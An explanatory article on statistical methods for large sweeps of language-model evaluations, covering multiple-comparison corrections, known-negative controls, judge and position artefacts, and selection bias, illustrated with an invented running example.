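# Known-negative controls and false positives in large sweeps of model evaluations

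## What is a sweep of model evaluations, and what is a false positive in one?

An evaluation of a language model is a test made up of questions, tasks or staged conversations, with a rule for scoring the model's answers. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use evaluations to measure abilities, such as mathematics, and behaviours, such as deceiving a user. They usually run a sweep, which is a set of evaluations covering many models, behaviours or settings at once. A sweep yields many comparisons, each testing one difference, such as the difference between a model and a baseline on one behaviour. With enough comparisons, some differences will look significant even if none are real. A false positive is a comparison that an analyst declares significant although the claimed effect does not exist.

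### What one evaluation yields

Suppose an evaluation has 500 items. A scorer (an answer key, a person, or a second language model acting as a judge) gives each of the model's answers a 1 if it shows the behaviour being tested and a 0 if not. The model's rate is the average of those marks, so 150 ones out of 500 make a rate of 30%.

A different 500 items would have given a slightly different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper that later work on this subject extends, handles this by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. What the analyst wants to know is the average over that population. The standard error describes how far a rate from $n$ items typically lands from it, and for marks of 0 and 1 it is

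$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

where $p$ is the rate. For 30% on 500 items this gives about 2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items.

Most claims, though, are about a difference between two models, and for these Miller recommends pairing, which means giving both models the same items and subtracting their scores item by item. The models tend to get the same items wrong, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. The standard error of the average difference is therefore usually smaller than it would be with two separate sets of items.

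Clustering has the opposite effect. Ten questions about one passage of text carry less information than ten questions about ten passages, and a formula that ignores this gives too small a standard error. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the standard error allowing for clusters was 3.05 times the naive one. An analyst using the naive figure would mistake an unremarkable gap of one standard error for a gap of about three.

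### How a sweep multiplies comparisons

Real sweeps get large quickly. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, stages conversations with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. The pilot run covered 14 models and 111 scenario instructions, with 36 default scoring dimensions, which gives 504 average scores, one for each model on each dimension. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so someone who scans the charts for the widest gap between any two models on any dimension is choosing among 3,276 differences, even if they never run a statistical test. The follow-up, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), used 181 scenarios, two auditors and three judges, and published a 95% confidence interval for each model on each dimension. Ordinary 95% intervals are not adjusted for how many are reported together.

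A set of $K$ models has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four models give 6 pairs and nine give 36. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses the example of a nine-model leaderboard where only the eight gaps between neighbours are of interest. It still counts all 36 comparisons, because a comparison that someone ran but didn't report could also have come out significant. Using two prompt wordings and three metrics for each pair raises the count from 36 to 216.

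### An invented sweep

A small made-up case will serve as the running example. None of its figures come from real models.

Eight models are each run on five behaviour evaluations of 500 items. The analyst compares each model with the same baseline, an older ninth model that answered the same items, and tests each of the 40 comparisons at the 1% level. Thirty-nine are not significant. In the one significant comparison, the model shows the behaviour on 150 items (30%) and the baseline on 120 (24%), a difference of 6 percentage points.

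The analyst uses a paired test because both models answered the same items. Both models show the behaviour on 84 of the items, the newer model alone on 66 and the baseline alone on 36. These counts give a standard error of 2 points for the difference, so the difference is three standard errors ($z = 3$), with a p-value of 0.0027. If the analyst had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error would have been 2.8 points and the p-value about 0.03, which is not significant at the 1% level.

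### The terms of the test

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the effect does not exist. In the example, it is the assumption that the two models have the same rate over the whole population of similar items.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the *p-value* as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. If the two models had equal rates and the other assumptions held, a gap of three standard errors or more, in either direction, would turn up about 27 times in 10,000, or 0.27% of the time. Because the calculation takes the null hypothesis as given, 0.27% can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true or that chance produced the gap. Greenland and colleagues list both readings as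 common mistakes.

The *nominal level* is the cut-off the analyst fixes in advance, and it equals the test's false-positive rate if the assumptions hold. At a level of 1%, a difference must exceed 2.58 standard errors, or about 5.2 points in the invented sweep.

*Power* is the probability that the test will detect a real effect of a given size. The invented sweep has about a 66% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points but only a 14% chance of detecting one of 3 points, so its 39 non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that those models match the baseline. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time at a 5% significance level takes about 969 independent questions under fairly ordinary conditions.

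The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four models with no true differences between them, answering 400 shared questions, and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair was significant in 19% of the runs. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but comparisons in a sweep are not independent because they share items and often models, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also notes.

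The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that if no effect exists anywhere, about 3 of 60 tests at the 5% level will still come out significant. An analyst who runs 60 such tests and finds 12 significant results should therefore expect up to a quarter of them to be false. Corrections for multiple comparisons tighten the cut-off for significance to limit one of these two rates.

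### Chance and artefact

A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all the assumptions were correct, but it doesn't show which assumption, if any, is wrong. Greenland and colleagues stress that the null hypothesis may be false, a large random error may have occurred, or something else in the procedure may have gone wrong. Either of the last two can produce a false positive in a sweep.

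One cause of a false positive is chance. The items may happen to suit one model, or a model's randomly sampled answers may happen to be worse than usual. A difference that arises this way doesn't tend to recur. If the 6-point difference is due to chance, a repeat with 500 fresh items has a 1% probability of finding a significant difference again, and a 0.5% probability of finding one in the same direction.

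The word "fresh" matters because running the same 500 items again redraws only the answers, so any error from the choice of items remains. Miller splits the random error into a part from the choice of items and a part from the randomness of the answers. In his example of right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, the choice of items accounts for a third of the variance. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a corresponding distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The news site Executive Gov summarises their two quantities as accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar ones.

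The other way is an artefact, a reproducible result caused by the measurement method rather than by the property being measured. An artefact is a systematic error, meaning one that does not shrink as the analyst tests more items, so it is worse in a large evaluation than in a small one. Suppose the true difference in the invented comparison is zero but a quirk of the procedure adds 3 points. The table gives the probability of a significant result at the 1% level for evaluations of different sizes.

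| Items | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) | Probability of significance, chance only | Probability of significance, 3-point artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4 | 10.3 | 1% | 3% |
| 500 | 2 | 5.2 | 1% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.6 | 1% | 66% |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1% | over 99.9% |

With more data, the differences that chance can produce become too small to matter. But when a difference comes from an artefact, more data only makes the analyst surer of a wrong answer. Correcting for many comparisons doesn't help much either, because a strict enough cut-off will hide a 3-point artefact at 500 items but not at 8,000.

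In practice, the best-documented source of the 3 points is a preference for certain answer positions or labels. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence from 43 models of a preference for option "A" that persisted when researchers randomised the order of the options, and describes such preferences as a fixed offset belonging to each model. Subtracting the baseline would remove an offset that all models shared, but these offsets differ between models and can even point in opposite directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models (models that score answers during training), found one that strongly favoured the last option while the others favoured the first. If the answer that counts as the behaviour is always in slot A, a model that prefers A will consistently seem to show more of the behaviour.

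The preference is not universal, and it may be small where it exists. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas. The first position attracted up to about 16% of the choices for a given kind of answer, compared with 10% under an even spread. The benchmark rotates the positions, which largely neutralises this effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no significant change in accuracy on a law-school admission test after shuffling. Small models changed 25–30% of their item results under shuffling, but gains and losses were about equal, so the changes were noise rather than an artefact, which would have pushed the results one way.

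Judge models are another source of false positives. A judge has its own error rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), and it can create a false difference between models if that rate depends on whose answers it is reading. Suppose both models in the invented comparison truly show the behaviour on 20% of items. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the baseline's clean answers and 12.5% of the other model's, the measured rates are 24% and 30%, which accounts for the whole 6-point difference. There is some reason to worry about this, though direct evidence is limited. In the *Petri* pilot, Anthropic found slight signs that some judges favour models from their own family. Findings about judges also go out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found almost none of the preference for long answers that studies from 2023 had reported as large.

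Prompt wording can move scores by as much as the invented difference. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. The size of the shift varied with the judge and the model under test, and on hard queries its direction could change too. An analyst therefore can't measure a prompt effect once and subtract it from every result.

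Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures how much of this ordinary error bars leave out. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge alone accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate, and prompt wording alone for under 0.5%. In his safety and political-ideology data, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. His remedy is to average over several judges and prompts, which reduces the error from choosing one of them but would not remove a bias that all the judges share.

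### Known-negative and positive controls

Laboratory scientists have long used controls to find errors of this sort, and the same two kinds apply to evaluations.

A known-negative control is a case built or chosen so that the claimed effect cannot be present, which the analyst runs through the same procedure as the real cases. For example, the analyst might enter one model twice under two names. Such controls are used to measure how often the procedure finds an effect where there is none. A positive control is a case in which the effect is known to be present, such as a model explicitly instructed to show the behaviour, and is used to test whether the procedure can find the effect at all. An analyst needs both, because a procedure that never declared anything significant would pass every known-negative control.

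Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a drug screen that uses both negative and positive controls. Researchers looking for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film leave some wells without any compound, where the film should grow, and treat others with an antibiotic known to stop it completely. If the film doesn't grow in the untreated wells, or grows in the antibiotic wells, the results for the new compounds are suspect. Hunter and colleagues also discuss a brain-stimulation experiment in which some people who received no intervention changed significantly in response accuracy. Something other than the stimulation probably affected that measure, so the researchers had to interpret the treated groups' changes in it with caution.

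A significant result on one known-negative control could be due to chance, so analysts run many controls and take the share that come out significant as the measured false-positive rate. The controls must also be open to the same errors as the real comparison. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, written for medical researchers, requires that whatever distorts the recording of the outcome of interest also affect the control. In the invented sweep, control items scored with an answer key would not show whether a judge model flags one model's answers too readily.

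## How surprising is one significant result among many comparisons?

The p-value of 0.0027 in the invented sweep would be striking if the analyst had made only one comparison. But the analyst made 40, and any of them could have produced such a gap by chance.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose a sweep has $m$ comparisons, no real effect exists in any of them, and each test has a false-positive rate of $a$. A single comparison then comes out non-significant with probability $1-a$. If the comparisons are independent, all of them do so with probability $(1-a)^m$, which leaves

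$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) = 1-(1-a)^m$$

If all eight models matched the baseline on every behaviour, the probability of at least one significant result among 40 comparisons at the 1% level would be $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%. The expected number of false positives would be $ma = 0.4$.

The invented p-value was 0.0027, well below 1%, so a fairer question is how often the smallest of 40 p-values would be that low or lower by chance. The same formula gives $1-0.9973^{40}$, about 10%. The widest of 40 chance differences would exceed 4.8 percentage points about half the time, so a gap of 6 points is wider than usual but not remarkable.

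These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which they are not. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of statistical notes, states that under any kind of dependence the family-wise error rate lies between $a$ and $ma$, here between 1% and 40%. The rate would be 1% if all 40 tests always agreed, and 40% if no sweep ever contained more than one false positive.

This overlap is why Mandujano Reyes found a rate of 19% rather than 26% for the six pairs of four models. A model that does well by chance on the shared questions affects three of the six pairs, so false positives tend to occur together. Fewer sweeps have any false positives, but the sweeps with at least one have more of them, and the average stays at 0.3 per sweep.

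All 40 comparisons in the invented sweep share a baseline, so they are correlated too. If the baseline's random error is as large as each model's, and the five evaluations are unrelated, the 33% falls to about 27% and the 10% to about 9%. The correlation matters more when several results are significant at once. A single chance error in the baseline's score could make five models look worse on the same behaviour, and an analyst might wrongly treat the five results as independent evidence.

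### Four correction procedures

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which tests each of the $m$ comparisons at the level $a/m$ or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by $m$ and compares it with $a$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $a$ however the comparisons depend on one another. The p-value of the invented result becomes $40 \times 0.0027 = 0.108$, which is not significant even at 5%. To be significant at 1%, the difference would have to be about 7.3 points.

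The Bonferroni correction, often called too strict, is almost exact when the tests are independent. For 40 independent tests, its cut-off is 0.00025 and the exact one is 0.000251. The cut-off can be much looser only if the tests are positively correlated.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions drawn from real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Differences between five of the 15 pairs of models were significant at the 5% level, and three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. One of those three was no longer significant under another defensible analysis of the same answers, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033.

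Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence among the tests, and it never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $a/m$, the next with $a/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. When only one p-value is small, Holm and Bonferroni give the same result, because both compare the smallest p-value with $a/m$.

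*evalci* applies the Holm correction to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant at the 5% level, including a 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The analysis had only total scores, so it could not pair the models' answers to each question. A paired test could have found more of the gaps significant.

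The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. The analyst chooses a limit $q$, sorts the p-values, and finds the largest rank $c$ for which

$$p_{(c)} \le \frac{c}{m}\,q$$

The $c$ smallest p-values then count as significant. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. When no effects exist, every discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate and the procedure controls both.

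The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has an advantage over Bonferroni when many of the effects are real. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which concerns training models to stop giving in to users, reports 166 tests, of which 77 remain significant at $q = 5\%$. The largest p-value among those 77 is 0.0228, whereas Bonferroni would have required about 0.0003. If 5% of the 77 were false positives, there would be about four of them, and the procedure can't identify which.

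The Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off can be looser than an uncorrected one. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested ten possible explanations for a model's errors on questions they wrote. An uncorrected test at 5% selected four and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected six, because with six small p-values out of ten the cut-off rises to 6%. All six patterns held up on separate questions. In the invented sweep, with only one small p-value, the cut-off at $q = 10\%$ is 0.0025. The result narrowly misses it, and could pass only if several other p-values lay just above 1%.

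The max-T permutation rule uses the data to work out how much the tests overlap. For the invented sweep it would go as follows:

1. For each item, shuffle the nine models' names at random among their answers, which removes any real difference between models but keeps the items' difficulty.
2. Recompute all 40 test statistics and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
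4. Take as the adjusted p-value the share of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

Under the assumptions that gave 9% above, the adjusted p-value would also be about 0.09, slightly lower than Bonferroni's 0.108. The rule controls the family-wise error rate when there are no real effects. Repantis and colleagues note that it needs further conditions when some effects are real.

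The gain is larger when comparisons overlap heavily. A grid of eight models and five prompts has 40 cells, and testing every cell against every other gives 780 comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends Romano and Wolf's step-down version here, which removes the strongest result and repeats the test on the rest. In the paper's simulations, the method worked well with about 30 or more items.

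### How likely is a significant result to be true?

None of these procedures gives the probability that a particular result is real. That depends on how common real effects are among the things the analyst tests. Let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons with a real effect. Among all comparisons, a share $\pi \times \text{power}$ will be real and significant, and a share $(1-\pi) \times a$ will be significant without being real. The probability that a significant result is true is therefore

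$$\frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\times a}$$

The invented sweep has 66% power to detect a true difference of 6 points and 14% power to detect one of 3 points. The last column of the table shows what happens if a 3-point artefact affects every comparison without a real effect: the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 14%.

| Share of comparisons with a real effect | Real effects of 6 points | Real effects of 3 points | Real effects of 6 points, with the artefact |
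|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 93% | 82% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 34% |
| 1% | 40% | 12% | 5% |

The formula does not include the number of comparisons. A large sweep makes a significant result less credible only if the extra comparisons are less likely to involve real effects, as is often the case when an analyst tests every model on every available behaviour.

Nobody knows $\pi$, but the other 39 results give some information about it. If a tenth of the comparisons had real differences of 6 points, the analyst would expect about three significant results. Finding only one is weak evidence that large effects are rarer than that, which makes the one result less likely to be real.

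The false-positive rate in the formula has to be the procedure's actual rate. In the middle row of the table, an artefact the analyst doesn't know about makes a result probably false when it would otherwise probably be true.

### A candidate that shrank

Repantis and colleagues also studied the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Their procedure, JANUS, screens possible explanations against randomly shuffled versions, then checks those that pass on a holdout. In one variant, they searched for patterns in 57 examples and held out 58.

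Each of the 34 candidate explanations was a property that some examples had and others lacked. The error rate differed by at least 10 percentage points between the two groups for 20 of these properties, but only one difference was significant at the 5% level, without adjustment for multiple comparisons. Examples with a high density of phrases naming entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest (p = 0.00825).

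If there were no real differences, 34 tests at the 5% level would produce 1.7 false positives on average, so one significant result is slightly fewer than expected by chance. If the tests were also independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.00825 or less about a quarter of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value was 0.28, the same as the Bonferroni value ($34 \times 0.00825$). On the holdout, the difference was in the same direction but fell from 36 points to 5.

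The true difference could still be far from zero. With 58 examples and an error rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, assuming that roughly half the examples had the property. A 95% interval around the holdout figure runs from about 31 points lower to about 21 points higher. A true difference of 15 points is well within that interval. In simulations of an audit of about this size, the full JANUS procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference only 3.8% of the time.

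The holdout gives no good evidence for the other 19 candidates either. Repantis and colleagues tested all 20 on it and three passed, meaning the difference kept its direction and was still at least 10 points. With a standard error of 13 points, about a fifth of candidates with no real effect would pass, or four out of 20.

### Why selected effects are exaggerated

Singling out a comparison because its estimated effect is large is enough to make that estimate likely to shrink on new data. An estimate can be large because the true effect is large or because random error happened to push it in the same direction, and selecting large estimates favours both. In new data the true effect is the same, but the random error is different and no longer tends to inflate the estimate.

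In the invented sweep, a true difference of 3 points passes the 5.2-point cut-off when chance adds at least 2.2 points. The significant estimates then average 6.2 points, about twice the true difference. They average 7.1 points if the true difference is 6, and 5.8 points in either direction if it is zero. The observed 6 points is fairly close to all three averages, so its size does little to indicate which true difference produced it.

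Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for a related case, in which a system tries $K$ candidate changes to itself and picks the one that scores best. On fresh items, the best candidate's measured gain is too high on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the candidates' measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16). With perfect measurement, $h^2$ is 1 and the winner's gain is not exaggerated. If all the candidates are equally good, $h^2$ is 0 and the winner's lead is entirely due to chance.

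The same $h^2$ determines how far to shrink a selected estimate. If the true differences in the invented sweep averaged zero and varied as much as the random error, $h^2$ would be one half, and the 6-point difference would shrink to a best estimate of 3 points.

Hu and Tang tested this on small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, choosing among four versions each time. When the models reused the same 16 items for each choice, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The formula's assumptions don't hold when items are reused, so the accumulated exaggeration has to be measured on held-out items.

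Leaderboards exaggerate the winner's score for the same reason. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks, ranking the models again on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale that excess to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 models ranked at the time, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues also tested their correction for this excess on 14 benchmarks, by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

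A similar adjustment applies to claims that a model beats guessing. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that a researcher who tries $t$ prompts and reports the best should compare it with the best of $t$ random guessers. They call the expected score of that guesser the maximum random baseline. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ items right, the baseline is

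$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the best of the $t$ guessers gets exactly $k$ right. For 100 two-way questions and ten prompts, the baseline is 57.5% instead of 50%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to reach the same baseline.

Yauney and Mimno ran six small models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of 200 sets of worked examples to put in the prompt. The best score beat ordinary guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those 255 (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline. The models were heavily compressed, which kept many scores near chance. In two sets of published results from other researchers, where the models scored further above chance and there were ten prompts each, the corresponding shares were 3.3% and 6.0%.

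### Which comparisons belong in the family?

Every correction needs a value for $m$, and that choice can determine whether a result is significant. The family is the set of comparisons that a correction covers. If the family is the whole sweep, the invented result has a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.108. If the family is only the five comparisons for that one model, the adjusted value is 0.0135, which is significant at 5%. If the analyst also tried two prompt wordings and three metrics for each comparison in the sweep, the family has 240 members and the adjusted value is 0.65.

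Papers differ in which tests they group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* puts all 166 of its tests in one family, on the grounds that the false discovery rate is a property of everything the paper reports. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are coherent, applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each model.

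Separate families are reasonable when each model gets its own verdict and the reader sees every verdict. They don't work for someone who scans all the models and reports the most striking result. With eight independent families, each held to a 5% family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. A sensible rule is to include in the same family every comparison that could have been reported as the main result.

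That rule includes prompts and metrics the analyst tried and dropped, but readers usually can't count those. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers that studied prompts with worked examples, all from a 2023 conference on language processing. Three describe their reported scores as the best over several prompts, and only one of those gives the number of times it used the evaluation set. Without that number, a reader can't compute a Bonferroni correction or a maximum random baseline.

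If three of the five invented evaluations were rewordings of one another, Bonferroni would still adjust for them as three comparisons, while max-T would adjust for them as little more than one. These near-duplicates would also distort an overall score, because averaging the five would count the same behaviour three times.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) reduces the effect of duplicates on overall rankings by giving a benchmark less weight when many others have similar descriptions. Two identical benchmarks that resemble no others together get the weight of one. Adding copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of 148 moved models by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting and 0.63 under this method. The method can do worse than equal weighting when models report different benchmarks, because a model's score on only one of several copies gets too little weight. Calculating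 the weights separately for each model removed this disadvantage in controlled tests. The method does not correct p-values.

### Does strict correction hide real dangers?

An analyst looking for dangerous behaviour may object to these corrections, because missing a danger could be far worse than doing follow-up work on a false alarm. Every correction that reduces false alarms also increases misses. The table shows this trade-off for the invented sweep, treating the 40 comparisons as independent.

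| Cut-off for each comparison | Smallest significant difference (points) | Chance of a false positive if no effects exist | Chance of detecting a true 6-point difference | Chance of detecting a true 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, uncorrected | 3.9 | 87% | 85% | 32% |
| 1%, uncorrected | 5.2 | 33% | 66% | 14% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 6.5 | 5% | 41% | 4% |
| Bonferroni at 1% | 7.3 | 1% | 25% | 2% |

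The objection is correct that Bonferroni would miss many real differences. At 1%, the sweep would miss three out of four true 6-point differences. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* makes a similar point about brain imaging, where one study may test about 16,000 locations. Wrongly marking one or two locations as active does little harm, so controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense there than trying to avoid every error. Controlling that rate helps less in the invented sweep, because there is only one discovery and it is either true or false.

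Correcting for multiple comparisons limits what an analyst may claim, but the analyst can still use a looser cut-off to decide what to test again. At the uncorrected 5% level, the invented sweep would produce about two false alarms on average, which is acceptable if retesting takes little effort. A result that passes only this looser cut-off would be poor grounds for announcing that a named model is dangerous.

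Naming priorities in advance also helps. If the analyst had declared before the sweep that one behaviour mattered most and given it its own family of comparisons, the invented result would be adjusted for eight comparisons instead of 40. Its adjusted p-value would be 0.022, which is significant at 5%. Choosing that behaviour after seeing the results would not justify the smaller family.

Adding more items can recover the lost power. Detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 2,600 items at the uncorrected 1% level and about 4,500 with a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. When scoring is automatic, running the extra items may take less effort than arguing over a borderline result.

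## How do known-negative controls measure the false-positive rate?

Every correction for multiple comparisons starts from a list of p-values and assumes that each one is accurate. If a test with a nominal level of 1% really gives false positives 10% of the time, correcting for 40 comparisons changes the cut-off but doesn't fix the p-values. The analyst has to measure the real rate, and can do so with known-negative controls.

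### Why corrections cannot repair wrong p-values

A common fault is a standard error that is too small. The table shows the consequences for 40 independent comparisons with no real effects.

| Standard error too small by | Actual false-positive rate at the nominal 1% level | Chance of at least one false positive after Bonferroni at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 40% | 12% | 68% |
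| 60% | 30% | over 99% |

In the last row, a difference that appears to be 3.66 standard errors, just enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold, is really about 1.5. Chance produces a difference that large about 14% of the time, so the sweep would still contain five or six false positives on average after the Bonferroni correction.

Shortfalls this large occur. An earlier version of Messing's paper gave a range of 40–60% across its demonstrations, which Kaplan (2026) repeats in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The current version gives a larger range of 53–70% for safety and political-ideology data.

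These percentages mostly describe the error in a single estimate. The error in a difference between two models may be smaller, because any error common to both cancels. Messing estimated the part that does not cancel for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using results from 17 models and six harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tasks). The effect of a harness varied from model to model with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

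Messing tested how often ordinary confidence intervals miss the right answer. Three judge models scored 4,676 pairs of chatbot replies under five prompt wordings, and he treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. A 95% interval from one judge and one wording should miss that average 5% of the time. These intervals did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they missed 22% of the time. A known-negative control allows the same kind of check on a significance test, because any significant result must be a false positive.

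### Counting the false positives

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the controls before seeing any results.
2. Run them through the same procedure as the real comparisons, including every choice that depends on the results.
3. Count the controls that come out significant and divide by the total.
4. Put a confidence interval on that share.
5. Compare the interval with the nominal level.

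The first step matters because an analyst who sees a significant result on a control can usually think of a reason the effect might have been real. Dropping that control would lower the measured rate without improving the procedure. The plan should also state the threshold for concluding that something is wrong. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for medical researchers, refers readers to a checklist for setting one in advance.

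Suppose the analyst of the invented sweep prepares 60 known negatives with 500 items each, and three are significant at the 1% level. The measured false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 14% by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when counts are small. If the true rate were 1%, three or more of the 60 controls would be significant only 2.2% of the time. The true rate is therefore probably above the nominal 1%, but it could be 2% or more than 10%.

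At a false-positive rate of 5%, 40 comparisons without real effects produce two false positives on average. At least one appears in 87% of such sweeps, compared with 33% at the nominal rate of 1%. The single significant result in the invented sweep is therefore unremarkable. If a tenth of the comparisons involve real differences of 6 points, which the test has a 66% chance of detecting, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% lowers the probability that a significant result is true from 88% to 59%.

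The interval from 2% to 14% assumes that the 60 controls are independent. If they all share one baseline, their errors are correlated, as in the sweep itself, and they give only as much information as far fewer independent controls would. Using different baselines, behaviours and sets of items reduces this correlation.

A few significant controls are normal even when nothing is wrong. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, a review of methods for health research, states that any significant control exposure casts doubt on the main association. That rule is too strict for a large set of controls. With 60 independent controls and a true false-positive rate of exactly 1%, at least one will be significant 45% of the time.

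### Running a control through the whole analysis

Putting the controls through the same analysis as the real comparisons is easy to get wrong, because much of an analysis happens before the final test. Suppose the analyst tried three prompts for the judge model and kept whichever gave the largest difference. If the controls use only that prompt, they measure the false-positive rate for one prompt, which could be 1%. But the analyst had three chances to get a false positive, and if those were independent, the rate for the whole procedure would be about 3%. To measure that rate, each control also has to go through all three prompts and keep its own largest difference. The same applies if the analyst removed items that looked broken, or added items until the result became clear.

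Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, make this argument about scientific uses of generative AI in general. They start from Bayes' theorem, which says how far an observation should change the odds that a claim is true. The prior odds are multiplied by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{convincing result} \mid \text{target present})}{\Pr(\text{convincing result} \mid \text{target absent})}$$

Here the target is whatever the researcher claims to have found. In a study with high power, the top of the fraction is already close to 1, so the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the bottom, which is the false-positive rate that a known-negative control measures.

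Kamitani and Shirakawa give a hypothetical example in which researchers use brain activity to reconstruct a picture that someone has seen. Image generators make realistic pictures whether or not the brain data contribute anything. If judges find 95% of genuine reconstructions realistic and 90% of spurious ones, genuine reconstructions pass only 1.06 times as often, and realism is almost worthless as evidence. Another test is to use the reconstruction to pick the original picture out of 100 candidates. If this succeeds 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time with a spurious one, the ratio is 90. The difference between the two ratios comes mainly from the false-positive rate, which researchers often don't measure.

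They express the bottom of the fraction as a measured effective number of options:

$$k_{\text{eff}}^{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{convincing result} \mid \text{target absent})}$$

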